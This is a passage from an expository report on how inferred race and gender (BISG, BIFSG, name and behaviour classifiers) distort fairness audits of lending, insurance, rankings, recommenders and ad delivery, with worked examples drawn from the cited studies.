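Even in mortgage data, inferred race does not always overstate disparities. Xin and colleagues report that Voicu (2018), who introduced BIFSG, found that inferred race could also shrink the estimated gap in a mortgage regression, depending on how the analyst entered it. Voicu also compared BIFSG with BISG on mortgage applications that include self-reported race. According to Appel and colleagues, BIFSG was slightly more accurate, with the largest improvement for Black applicants, the group that BISG identifies worst.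 The comparison may slightly favour BIFSG because its original table of first names also came from mortgage applications.

### Small-business loans

Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors*, found an error in the opposite direction. They studied loan applications that small businesses made between 2017 and 2019 through Lendio, an online marketplace. Their benchmark was a probability of race based on images, which they compared with the BISG probability. The racial gap in approval rates was 2.3 percentage points with the images and 1.4 points with BISG, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025). Greenwald and colleagues put the understatement at 43%. (The rounded figures give 39%.)

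The BISG figure came from the weighted estimator, so the result agrees with the mortgage data. It does not contradict Baines and Courchane, because different uses of BISG can err in different directions.

An understatement of this size could arise even if the errors were unrelated to the outcome. If the approval gap is the same in every neighbourhood and for every surname, and the probabilities are calibrated, the weighted estimator returns the true gap multiplied by the share of the variation in group membership that the probabilities explain. If BISG explained about 60% of that variation, a true gap of 2.3 points would be estimated as 1.4.

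Greenwald and colleagues, however, found that BISG's errors were large for Black applicants and correlated with socioeconomic conditions. BISG also understated the racial gap more for traditional lenders than for fintech lenders, which operate mainly online. A regulator who ranked lenders by their BISG-estimated gaps could therefore get the order wrong, even if BISG understated every lender's gap.

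The correlation also affects which applicants a lender has an incentive to approve. BISG gives Dana Halbrook, the invented applicant from the first section, a 72% probability of being Black in the original tract and 18% in the richer, mostly White tract. A lender trying to improve its BISG record therefore gets credit for 0.72 of a Black approval when it approves a White applicant named Halbrook in the original tract, four times the 0.18 it gets for approving a Black applicant named Halbrook in the mostly White one.

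According to Greenwald and colleagues, lending to Black borrowers would increase if regulators used self-identified race instead of inferred race. Lending would also shift towards affluent areas, where each Black borrower would be fully counted as Black.

### Car insurance

Xin and colleagues separated the shrinking caused by mixed groups from the distortion caused by outcome-related error. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who held driving licences and lived in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for that voter's ZIP code, age and gender, using figures from a price-comparison website. The premiums assume a clean record, good credit, the minimum cover that the state requires and a 2017 Honda Accord.

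These premiums are hypothetical. Since the imaginary driver always has the same record, credit and car, a racial gap can arise only because racial groups differ in where they live, their ages and their share of women.

The labels came from BIFSG, using the group with the highest probability. The table gives the number of voters in thousands.

| Reported race | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Labelled Hispanic | Labelled Asian | Labelled other | Share of the group found |
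|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,126.3 | 82.0 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 12.7 | 91% |
| Black | 140.1 | 280.5 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 65% |
| Hispanic | 12.4 | 4.0 | 74.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 79% |
| Asian | 6.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 17.9 | 4.1 | 57% |
| Other | 22.7 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 13% |
| Share of labels that are right | 86% | 74% | 74% | 67% | 20% | |

For Black voters, the 73.9% that the paper calls accuracy is the figure in the bottom row, not the 65% in the last column.

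The next table compares each group's average premium with that of White voters, in dollars a month. The last two columns control for age, gender, and the ZIP code's family income, poverty and unemployment.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race | Reported race, with controls | Inferred race, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
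| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

Xin and colleagues calculated the "mixing alone" column by replacing each voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported race, then comparing these averages by inferred label. This makes the labelling error independent of premium within each reported race, because every Black voter, for example, has the same premium whether BIFSG labelled them correctly or not.

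The errors in the table explain the $1.71 gap. People labelled Black are 74% Black and 22% White, with a few from other groups, so their average is $2.08 above the true White average instead of $2.66. People labelled White are 11% Black, and their average is $0.37 above the true White average. The gap between the two labelled groups is therefore $1.71, about a third smaller than the true gap.

Using each voter's own premium introduced outcome-related error, which doubled the measured gap from $1.71 to $3.42. The audit therefore overstated the true gap by 29%. If both errors had been slightly different, they could have cancelled, and the audit would have reported the correct gap despite them.

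The outcome-related error came largely from geography. BIFSG labelled on average 541 too few Black voters in each ZIP code. But for every 1,000 Black voters above the number that the group's overall share would predict, it added about 224 labels too many. The shortfall became a surplus in the ZIP codes with the largest Black populations. (The paper defines this error as the true count minus the inferred one, but its regression results match the error table only with the sign reversed.)

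Premiums also varied with the racial makeup of ZIP codes. Black voters in ZIP codes with unusually many Black voters had premiums above the Black average, and White voters in ZIP codes with unusually many White voters had premiums below the White average. Black voters BIFSG labelled White therefore tended to live where insurance was cheap, and White voters it labelled Black tended to live where it was expensive, so both errors widen the measured gap.

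After Xin and colleagues accounted for racial make-up and local poverty, the remaining labelling errors were still correlated with premiums. This agrees with the last two columns of the table. Controlling for local income, poverty and unemployment reduced the Black–White gap by about a third, but inferred race still overstated the gap by 31%.

The controls worked much better for other groups. With controls for age and gender only, the gap for "other" voters was $1.76 with reported race and $1.77 with inferred race. Yet four in five people inferred to be "other" belonged to a different group. The gaps could only match so closely because the errors happened to cancel, so the match is a poor reason to trust the label.

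A weighted estimator might have done better here, but Xin and colleagues tested only hard labels. Two voters of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code have the same premium whatever their race. This is nearly the condition under which Chen and colleagues proved that weighting has no bias, provided the probabilities are right. With real policies, premiums would also depend on driving records and credit, and racial differences in these within a ZIP code could bias the weighted estimator.

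### Whether inferred race gets the direction right

The two most direct studies disagree on whether inferred race correctly shows which group does worse. If it does, an auditor might accept an inaccurate estimate of the disparity's size.

*Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) used data from the ride-hailing company Uber, some of whose customers had reported their own race and agreed to let researchers use the answer. The study measured racial differences in several outcomes, including customers' exposure to pollution and whether they had an iPhone. It inferred race using BIFSG, the Ethnicolr name classifier and the neighbourhoods where customers started and ended their trips.

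Appel and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Uber study, report that the five methods gave different estimates of the size of each gap. For every outcome, though, at least four of the five gave the same direction.

For some outcomes, only four of the five methods found a gap in the right direction. An auditor normally uses one method and could have chosen the one that reversed the gap or missed it. Appel and colleagues take this as a reason to run several methods and compare the results. This helps when the methods make different mistakes, but methods that all use location can agree with each other and still be wrong.

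Another weakness of the location method is that the label and exposure to pollution both depend on where a person goes. This is the situation in which the thresholded estimator exaggerated the gap in the town of two neighbourhoods. Appel and colleagues describe the location method as more effective than the others at measuring differences in exposure to pollution, but the clearer gap it shows isn't necessarily more accurate.

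Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, found that some methods reversed the direction of a gap. They used 267,212 loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small American businesses during the Covid pandemic, and kept only borrowers who had reported their race. The outcome was whether the borrower got the loan from a fintech lender. They compared six methods of labelling people:

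- surname only
- ZIP code only
- BISG
- BIFSG
- Zest Race Predictor (ZRP), a machine-learning model trained on voter files
- NamePrism, a name classifier designed to recognise nationalities

Each borrower got the label with the highest probability. The study also included BIRDiE, a correction method that estimates the gap without labelling individuals.

BIFSG overstated the gap between Hispanic and White borrowers by more than 40%, while NamePrism understated it by about 30%. BIFSG also reversed the direction of the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers. BISG, BIFSG and ZRP all reversed the direction of the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

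How well a method identified people's race was a poor guide to how well it measured gaps. The table ranks the methods, with 1 as the best. The first column ranks them by F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Method | Identifying Black borrowers | Black–White gap | Black–Hispanic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname only | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| ZIP code only | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| BISG | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| BIFSG | 1 | 3 | 7 |
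| ZRP | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| NamePrism | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| BIRDiE | not applicable | 1 | 2 |

The methods' ranking for measuring the Black–Hispanic gap is almost the reverse of their ranking for identifying Black borrowers. BIFSG was the best at identifying Black borrowers but the worst at measuring this gap. NamePrism measured the gap best, although its F1 score for Black borrowers was only about 0.2. At the 2023 conference that Appel and colleagues summarise, the statistician Cory McCartan, who helped to develop BIRDiE, said more generally that a method can mislabel more people than another and still estimate a gap more accurately.

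NamePrism labelled 3% of the borrowers Black, though 24% had reported being Black. With so few labels, it could reach an F1 score of about 0.2 only if most of them were right, so its false discovery rate (FDR) was probably low. A low FDR matters more than finding every member of a group, as long as the missed members are typical of that group.

NamePrism's "White" label was far worse. NamePrism labeled 83% of borrowers White, but only 56% had reported being White, so at least about a third of those it labeled White were not. This would distort any comparison with White borrowers but would not affect the comparison between Black and Hispanic borrowers.

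Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez don't isolate the cause of the reversals. The errors may be related to the outcome, but mixing several groups could also reverse a small gap even if the errors are independent of the outcome. Suppose that 30% of Hispanic borrowers, 28% of Asian borrowers and 15% of White borrowers use a fintech lender, and that 25% of the people labelled Hispanic and 5% of those labelled Asian are actually White. The measured rates are then 26.3% for Hispanic borrowers and 27.4% for Asian borrowers, which reverses the true 2-point gap.

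All the reversals that the study describes are between two minority groups. None of the mortgage, business or insurance tests reports a reversed gap between Black and White people. This gives auditors some reason to trust the direction of a large Black–White gap, but much less reason to trust comparisons between two minority groups or draw conclusions from a gap of a point or two.

In the mortgage data, Black applicants did worse in mostly Black tracts than elsewhere, and in most tracts they also did worse than their White neighbours. Because both differences point the same way, the estimated Black–White gap is unlikely to be reversed. It could be reversed for an outcome where the two differences point in opposite directions.

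Inferring group from neighbourhood can make the wrong group appear favoured. One of the invented lenders in the previous section had no overall gap because it favoured group b within each neighbourhood. If that lender raised its approval rates for group b by 2 points in both neighbourhoods, group b would lead overall by 2 points, but an auditor who labelled people by neighbourhood would find group a ahead by 24.

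### How far to trust the benchmarks

These studies are good evidence of how inferred labels change the measured size of one gap in one set of records. Random sampling error hardly matters in samples of millions. The comparisons can't establish whether a lender discriminates, because a raw approval gap doesn't account for creditworthiness. An error measured for mortgages also may not apply to car insurance, or to mortgages at a different cutoff.

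The results of these tests also depend on the benchmark, which has errors of its own. In some administrative records, someone else decides which race to record for a person. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite Dobre and Witzen (2023), who found evidence that mortgage lenders are more likely to record a race that differs from the applicant's own answer when the lender and applicant belong to different racial groups.

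Errors in benchmark race labels shrink the measured gap, just as errors in inferred labels do, as long as they are unrelated to the outcome. In the mortgage studies, that would make the benchmark gap too small, so some of the overstatement attributed to BISG could come from the benchmark. In the Lendio study, if race judged from images contains errors of this kind, the true approval gap was larger than the measured 2.3 points, and BISG missed more than the estimated 43% of it.

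Images also capture how a person looks to someone else, which differs slightly from self-reported race. Perceived race may be the better benchmark for studying how loan officers treat the people they see, but it is less suitable for checking a method like BISG, which is designed to predict self-reported race.

Self-reported race doesn't depend on an observer's judgment, but only some people report it. The Paycheck Protection Program sample leaves out every borrower who did not give their race. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite García and Darity (2022), who found that the decision to report was correlated with economic outcomes. The Uber study similarly includes only customers who agreed to share their answers. In both cases, errors in inferred race could be different among the people left out.

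The benchmark gap also depends on how voters are sorted into racial categories. Xin and colleagues counted every voter who reported Hispanic ethnicity as Hispanic, whatever race the voter had chosen. The Black average therefore excludes voters who reported being both Black and Hispanic. Counting them as Black would change the gap even if premiums stayed the same.

Voter files are large, but several inference tools were built from them. The name lists in common BISG and BIFSG software come partly from the voter files of six southern states, including North Carolina, and ZRP was trained on the files of North Carolina, Georgia and Florida. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez avoided voter files for this reason.

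Xin and colleagues used one of these packages to label North Carolina voters, and the package's name statistics probably came partly from those same voters. An auditor working elsewhere in the country should therefore expect more errors than the North Carolina table contains.

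## Experiments with rankings and recommendations

A lending audit counts every applicant equally, so one wrong label among thousands barely changes the result. In a ranked list, a wrong label near the top changes the measured gap far more than one near the bottom.

In most experiments with ranked lists, researchers feed inferred groups into an algorithm designed to make the ranking fairer, then use the true groups to check whether it worked. Unlike in the lending tests, errors in the inferred groups change the ranking itself, as well as any measurement of its fairness that uses those groups.

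### One wrong label in a list of ten

Suppose a recruiting site ranks ten candidates, with men in positions 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 and women in the other five. If position k has the commonly used weight of 1/log₂(k + 1), the top position gets 22% of all exposure and the tenth gets 6%. Each row after the first changes one candidate's gender label.

| Wrong label | Men's exposure | Women's exposure | Measured gap | Average woman's exposure, relative to the average man's |
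|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 40.7% | Men ahead by 18.7 points | 69% |
| Man in position 1 labelled a woman | 37.3% | 62.7% | Women ahead by 25.3 points | 112% |
| Man in position 9 labelled a woman | 52.7% | 47.3% | Men ahead by 5.4 points | 60% |
| Woman in position 10 labelled a man | 65.7% | 34.3% | Men ahead by 31.4 points | 78% |

The mistake at the top of the ranking reverses the gap. The same mistake in position 9 leaves men ahead but moves the two usual measures of the gap in opposite directions. The gap in total exposure (fourth column) shrinks because women gain position 9. The gap in average exposure (last column) grows because men lose their lowest-ranked member, which raises the average for the rest.

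The top places' share of exposure depends on the length of the list and the weight given to each position. In a list of 1,000, logarithmic weights give the top ten places about 4% of the exposure. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, consider those weights unrealistically flat and use weights that fall by 1.5% with each position, which would give the top ten places 14%.

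### When an auditor can recover the true gap

Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, worked out when the true unfairness of a ranking can be calculated from wrong labels. They cover three measures for two groups, a and b:

- Pairwise parity is the chance that a random member of a ranks above a random member of b, minus the chance of the reverse.
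- Exposure parity is b's share of the exposure minus a's share. A proportional ranking scores zero only if the groups are the same size.
- Normalized discounted difference (rND) compares b's share of the top j places with its share of everyone, ignoring the sign, and averages the differences over all j with more weight on the top.

The paper's opening example is a ranked list of four job applicants: Bob, Charles, Alicia and Clair. Both men rank above both women, so pairwise parity is as far from zero as it can be. If a tool labels Charles a woman and Clair a man, the labels in ranked order are man, woman, woman, man. Applicants labeled as men then rank higher in two of the four mixed-gender pairs, and those labeled as women rank higher in the other two, so the measured pairwise parity is zero.

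Without some assumption about the errors, the auditor cannot do better than this. The proof compares two hypothetical cases, illustrated here with 100 candidates, half of them men. In the first, gender has nothing to do with rank, but the tool labels everyone in the top half a man and everyone in the bottom half a woman. In the second, all the men rank above all the women and the tool is always right. The auditor sees 50 "men" above 50 "women" in both cases, and so cannot tell the perfectly fair ranking from the most unfair one possible.

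An auditor could distinguish these two worlds with a small sample of true genders, since the tool is right half the time in one and always in the other. But to calculate the true gap from the error rates, the auditor also has to know how the errors relate to rank. Ghazimatin and colleagues examined the possible links between true group, label and score, and found two useful cases where the gap can be recovered.

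The first is independent error. They expect this when, for example, a tool infers gender from names and the ranking comes from cognitive tests. The second is that, among people with the same inferred label, the true group is unrelated to the score. This could hold when the ranking system uses the inferred label and has no other information related to group. This condition resembles the one under which the weighted estimator is unbiased, and it makes the errors outcome-related.

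The corrections use F, the FDR of a label, and M, the share of a group that the tool labels wrongly. The attenuation factor is f = 1 − F(a) − F(b), and m is defined as 1 − M(a) − M(b).

| Measure | True value under independent error | True value if rank depends on group only through the label |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise parity | measured ÷ f | measured × m |
| Exposure parity | (measured − M(a) + M(b)) ÷ m | f × (measured + 1) + 2F(a) − 1 |
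| rND | measured ÷ m | measured × f |

Pairwise parity measures where people with a given label rank, so under independent error its accuracy depends on the false discovery rates (FDRs), the share of people given each label who don't belong to that group. The other two metrics measure which groups hold a given position, so their accuracy depends instead on the share of each group that is labelled wrongly. They differ in this from approval rates, which are not distorted by missing most of a group if the error is independent.

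The corrections in the two columns have opposite effects. Independent error mixes the groups together, so the correction enlarges the measured gap. In the other case, the labels separate high and low ranks better than the true groups do, so the correction shrinks it. Suppose the groups are the same size and the tool mislabels 20% of each, which makes f and m both 0.6. For the same ranking, labels and error rates, a measured pairwise gap of 12 points then means a true gap of 20 points under the first assumption and 7.2 under the second.

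The formulas also describe a ranking process, and a single list can differ greatly from it. In the list of ten, the tool mislabelled one of the five men and none of the women. If that man is in position 1, the corrected exposure gap favours women by 6.7 points. If he is in position 9, it favours men by 31.8. Averaged over which of the five men is mislabelled, the corrected gap equals the true gap of 18.7 points in men's favour, but an auditor with one list sees only one of the five possible results.

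### Testing the correction

On simulated data, the correction works as the algebra predicts. Ghazimatin and colleagues drew scores for two groups, flipped group labels at random and varied the number of people from 100 to 100,000. The corrected values approached the true values as the number of people grew. They then fixed one group's error rate at 30% and raised the other's from 10% to 90%. The estimates became erratic near 70% because the formulas divide by m, which is zero at that point.

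They also used four real or realistic datasets. Two were meant to fit independent error:

- about 22,000 authors on the book site Goodreads, ranked by number of fans, with gender inferred from first names (90% accurate)
- 2,900 English and German footballers from a video game's player data, ranked by market value, with nationality inferred from surnames (77% accurate)

For both, the corrected values were much closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones on all three measures.

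The other two datasets were criminal defendants with risk scores from the COMPAS tool and a fictional set of IBM employees. The researchers set up these experiments so that the second assumption held, or nearly held. They inferred the label from the half of the features most related to group, then predicted the ranking score from that label and the remaining features. The correction reduced the average error for pairwise and exposure parity. It did badly on rND for the IBM data, where the top 10% of a small list contains few people, and on the COMPAS data when the labels were inferred with a random forest.

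These last two tests are weaker evidence for the correction than they seem. The average true pairwise gap was 0.4 points in the COMPAS data and 3.7 points in the IBM data. The error rates in these tests imply that the correction multiplies the measured gap by 0.06 to 0.26. A correction that shrinks a gap this much will tend to look accurate when the true gap is close to zero.

Ghazimatin and colleagues also compared their method with buying true labels for a sample of people, mostly near the top of the list. Buying labels matched their method only when the sample was large. But their method used true labels for 80% of the records (60% to train the tool and 20% to estimate its error rates), so it saves money only where labeled records already exist.

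An independent test in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) gave less favourable results. It used 97 searches over a collection of 6.5 million Wikipedia articles, grouped by the place, gender or period they concern. The table shows the average error in rND when each attribute has two groups. KDEy estimates the mix of groups in a set of results without labelling each item.

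| Attribute | Counting the inferred labels | Correction for independent error | Correction for the second assumption | KDEy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place (Africa or elsewhere) | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Gender (female or other) | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Period (before 1900 or later) | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.017 |

Neither correction did better than counting the inferred labels uncorrected. A likely reason is that both apply error rates from a general sample to the results of one search, which are a selected group and may have different error rates. A name-based tool that is 95% accurate across a recruiting site could be much less accurate among the candidates for a particular job if that job attracts people from a country whose names the tool often misclassifies.

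KDEy avoids this by running the same search on a separate pool of articles whose groups are known, and learning from those results how the classifier behaves. When Jaenich and colleagues gave the two older corrections error rates from the same source, the corrections became less accurate, with errors of 0.042 or more for the period attribute. The researchers take this as a sign that the assumptions do not hold for search results, but noise could also explain it, since they kept at most 200 articles per group. KDEy's lead over plain counting was not statistically significant with two groups, but with several groups it was significant at the 1% level for all three attributes, and at the 0.1% level for one of them. Every method except the simplest baseline gave worse estimates for the top 50 results, which are what most people see, than for the top 1,000.

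### When the ranking itself uses inferred groups

A company that finds a ranking unfair may re-sort it, and might use inferred groups if it has no record of people's actual ones. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson tested how well re-sorting works with inferred groups. They used DetConstSort, an algorithm from LinkedIn's work on search results for recruiters. It moves people up or down until each group has at least its proportional share of the top k places, for every k. If women are 30% of the candidates, at least three of the top ten must be women.

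The labels came from five inference tools. EthCNN, Ethnicolr and NamePrism infer race from names, Genderize infers gender from names, and DeepFace infers both from photographs.

In simulations, Ghosh and colleagues gave people random scores and varied the accuracy of the labels from 10% to 100%. Fairness measured by people's true groups fell steadily as accuracy fell, and some re-sorted lists were less fair than the original lists. A standard measure of ranking quality, which rewards putting high scorers first, hardly changed, so a company that tracked only quality would not have noticed the loss of fairness.

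They then re-sorted three real rankings: 3,251 chess players by rating, 3,308 startup founders by funding, and 1,115 equestrian athletes by ranking points. Gender was self-reported. Three crowd workers judged each person's race from a photograph and the majority label was used, so the benchmark is perceived race.

Some groups ended up worse off than if nobody had intervened:

- Hispanic men in the chess ranking had fewer of the top places after re-sorting with EthCNN and Genderize than before. The tools had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, and those 17 helped to fill the places meant for the group. Three Hispanic men were labelled White.
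- Women in the chess ranking received less attention than in the original list when the labels came from names. The tools took some highly rated men for women, so the algorithm saw less need to move actual women up.
- Hispanic men in the equestrian ranking were not disadvantaged originally but became so, according to the paper's discussion.

With EthCNN and Genderize, the chess ranking as a whole was also less fair than the original. The equestrian rankings came much closer to the fair benchmark on average, although Asian men stayed near the bottom under most of the tools.

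A high FDR causes most of the harm in these cases, because the reserved places go to people outside the group. Among the founders, all five people whom the tools labelled Hispanic men were White or Asian, so the algorithm could not help any Hispanic man. Small groups are especially vulnerable to labelling errors. NamePrism mislabelled three highly ranked Black founders, which left too few people labelled as Black men near the top, so the algorithm moved two low-ranked Black men to very high positions.

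Ghosh and colleagues measured fairness with recorded gender and perceived race, so their results show how errors in inferred labels distort the algorithm's correction of a ranking. An audit that used the same inferred labels as the algorithm would miss this distortion, because DetConstSort is designed to give each labelled group its share of the top places. The audit would find a proportional ranking however many labels were wrong.

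Re-sorting can also make labelling errors depend on rank. If a tool mislabels women at random, regardless of rank, re-sorting moves up the women it labelled correctly but not those it labelled as men. The label is then related to position among women, so an auditor can no longer use the correction for independent error.

### Re-sorting or retraining

In *Hidden or Inferred* (2024), Olulana, Cachel and colleagues compared re-sorting with training the ranking model to be fair from the start. They used data on law students, professional basketball players, COMPAS defendants and Boston Marathon runners. They trained the models using people's recorded sex, then flipped the sex labels for a growing share of the people to be ranked and measured fairness using the original labels.

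The specially trained model became less fair as errors increased in three of the four datasets. It had learned to give members of the disadvantaged group a bonus, which mislabelled members no longer received. Fairness changed less with re-sorting, partly because there were only two groups. When every label is wrong, the labels and the group sizes are both swapped, so DetConstSort returns the same list as when every label is right.

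Using inferred sex gave fairer exposure than ignoring sex when up to about 15 to 20% of the inferences were wrong. Olulana and colleagues give a more cautious limit of 10% in their summary. These thresholds come from flipping sex labels at random, which is a mild kind of error.

The way a company handles people it cannot label can push its error rate past the limit. Olulana and colleagues tried three commercial services that infer sex from names. One of them, Namsor, labelled 397 of the 992 basketball players, all correctly. The researchers counted the other 595 as women, the disadvantaged group, so that no woman would lose a bonus. But 464 of them were men, which raised the error rate from zero to 47%.

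Using probabilities instead of labels helps somewhat. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) limits the expected number of people from each group in the top k places, adding up probabilities much as the weighted estimator does. Its rankings scored 2 to 10% higher on fairness than those of earlier methods.

They also proved that if the goal is equal numbers from two groups, even the best method can only guarantee that neither group gets more than roughly 1 + 1/√k times its half of the top k places. That allows an excess of about 10% in the top 100 and 50% in the top 4. Some excess is unavoidable because, if each person has a 50% chance of belonging to either group, the top two people will belong to the same group half the time, however the algorithm orders them. These chance imbalances average out as more places are counted.

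The guarantee assumes that the group probabilities are correct and that each person's group is independent of everyone else's. It also treats scores as fixed and groups as random, which rules out any link between group and score among people with the same probability. For BISG, this would mean that scores do not differ between Black and White people named Halbrook in the same tract.

### Recommenders that infer their users' gender

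Fairness audits of recommender systems usually compare groups of people who receive the recommendations. An auditor might ask whether a film site's suggestions suit women as well as they suit men.

Most evaluations take recorded attributes as given. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), for example, tests recommenders built on language models with users grouped by details such as gender, age and occupation. Very few studies measure the same gap in recommendation quality with both recorded and inferred gender. The closest ones infer gender to make recommendations fairer, then check the results using recorded gender. They test whether the correction works, but not how errors in inferred gender change the measured gap.

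Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes*, hid the gender of some users in two datasets, MovieLens (film ratings) and Tenrec (reactions to online videos). A classifier inferred the missing genders from what people had watched. The table shows, in percentage points, the gap between men and women in the average predicted chance of liking an item.

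| Training | MovieLens, 10% of genders known | MovieLens, 50% known | Tenrec, 10% known | Tenrec, 50% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt at fairness | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Fairness for users of known gender only | 1.59 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Fairness with inferred gender for the rest | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Worst-case method | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| All genders known | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

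Correcting for gender using inferred labels narrowed the gap on MovieLens. On Tenrec, where the classifier was less accurate, it left a slightly larger gap than making no correction. Shi and colleagues' own method allows for errors in the labels by training the recommender against the worst case among all the ways the true groups could differ from the inferred ones, given the classifier's error rate. This closed most of the gap and reduced prediction accuracy by about 2%.

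Shi and colleagues also replaced the classifier's predictions with true gender labels, some of which they flipped at random. When more than 20% of the labels were wrong, using them was no better than ignoring everyone whose gender was unknown. That is close to the threshold in the learning-to-rank study.

Inference from behaviour often fails to meet that standard. In *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025; a different team from the insurance study) used several language-model annotators to guess users' gender from their films or music, then took the majority vote. The vote was correct for 76% of MovieLens users and 72% of users of the music site Last.fm. In the version of MovieLens that Shi and colleagues used, 73% of users were of one gender, so giving everyone that label would be almost as accurate.

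Grouping users by similar behaviour, without a language model, identified gender correctly for only 52 to 63% of users. Xin, Sun and colleagues gave such groups to four existing fairness methods that need gender labels. They then measured how well a classifier could still detect a user's true gender from the recommender's internal profile, where a score of 0.5 means not at all. On MovieLens, a standard model with no fairness training scored 0.716. The four methods scored between 0.705 and 0.723, and two of them did slightly worse than the standard model. The team's own method scored 0.597.

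That method estimates how often each annotator confuses men and women, and assumes that a guess is unrelated to the user's profile once true gender is known. The assumption is hard to accept here because the annotators guess from the user's viewing or listening history, which is also the data used to train the recommender.

A hypothetical film site shows how errors in inferred gender could distort a fairness measurement. The site has 100 men and 100 women, and most of its data reflects men's tastes. The men like 30% of its suggestions, as do 40 of the women, who watch much the same films as the men. The other 60 women like only 20%, so the average for all women is 24% and the true gap is 6 percentage points. A tool that infers gender from viewing history labels those 40 women as men. An audit using these labels would find 30% for "men" and 20% for "women", a gap of 10 points. If the tool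 had instead mislabeled 40 women at random, the audit would have found a gap of about 4 points.

### Where the errors are likely to be related to the outcome

| | Loan applications | Rankings of people | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose group the auditor infers | The applicant's | The ranked person's | The user's |
| Outcome | Approval or price | Position in the list | How well the suggestions suit the user |
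| Usual source of the label | Surname and address | Name or photograph | Viewing, listening or buying history |
| Link between error and outcome | Strong, through neighbourhood | Often weaker, but it depends on the ranking | Probably strong, because both come from the same behaviour |

Rankings with labels inferred from names are the most favourable case for measuring fairness. A first name reveals less about income than an address does, and an author's name has little obvious connection with their number of fans, except through gender. The good results on the Goodreads data fit this explanation.

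Errors in inferred gender can still be correlated with rank through nationality or ethnicity. Tools that infer gender from names misgender Chinese women far more often than most other women. If a recruiting site also ranks Chinese applicants lower, the women whom the tool labels as men will rank lower on average than other women, and the audit will understate men's ranking advantage.

The problem in recommenders looks more like the one in lending, and may be worse. BISG uses information that the lender may not use in its decision, whereas a tool that infers gender from viewing history uses the same data as the recommender. The invented film site suggests that the measured gap would then tend to be too large, as it was for Black drivers in the insurance data, but nobody seems to have tested this against recorded gender.

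## Audits of ad delivery with inferred race

An advertising platform works much like a recommender. The advertiser chooses an audience and a budget, and the platform's delivery algorithm decides who in that audience sees the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. An outside auditor learns how many people saw the ad, but nobody outside the platform can look up which people they were. In lending, by contrast, an auditor can look up whether a particular applicant got the loan.

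Auditors therefore have to assign each person a race before the ad runs, when they draw up the list of people it may reach. Most have taken race from the voter files of the few states that record it. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied audits that infer race instead. They proved that, under their model of delivery, labelling errors can hide a racial skew but cannot create one, and they proposed a correction. The proof assumes that the errors are independent, and in the example below the correction gives a false alarm in about a quarter of audits where there is no skew.

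### Why one ad proves little

Suppose an auditor targets a job ad at equal numbers of men and women, and 55% of the people who see it are men. The algorithm may have rated the job as more suitable for men, but women may also have cost more to reach. Platforms auction each chance to show someone an ad, and an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for the users other advertisers want most.

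In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested how budget affects who sees an ad. They ran identical Facebook ads targeting the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of viewers at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. A 55% male audience is therefore quite possible even if the algorithm ignores the ad's content.

The audience for an ad can also be racially unbalanced even when the uploaded list is balanced. The auditor uploads names and addresses, the platform matches them to accounts, and some groups match more often than others. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and White voters. They estimated that the audience Facebook could reach, weighted by how many ads each person sees, was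 42% Black and 58% White. Differences in match rates could explain the imbalance.

In a paired-ad audit, the auditor runs two ads at the same time, to the same audience and with the same budget. Prices, match rates and the mix of people online affect both ads equally, so any difference in who sees them must come from how the algorithm treats their content. The skew is the difference between the two ads in the share of viewers who belong to a given group.

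Ali and colleagues advertised three lists of the year's best albums this way. Black users made up 55% of the viewers for a general list, 87% for a hip-hop list and 20% for a country music list. The general list is the natural baseline, so the hip-hop ad's skew was 32 percentage points. Looking only at the 87% would overstate the algorithm's effect, since even the general ad reached slightly more Black users than White ones.

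The same method found skews in ads for jobs and housing:

- Ads for lumber jobs went to an audience over 70% White and over 90% male.
- Ads for janitors went to an audience over 75% Black and over 65% female.
- The share of Black viewers ranged from 51% to over 72% among housing ads.

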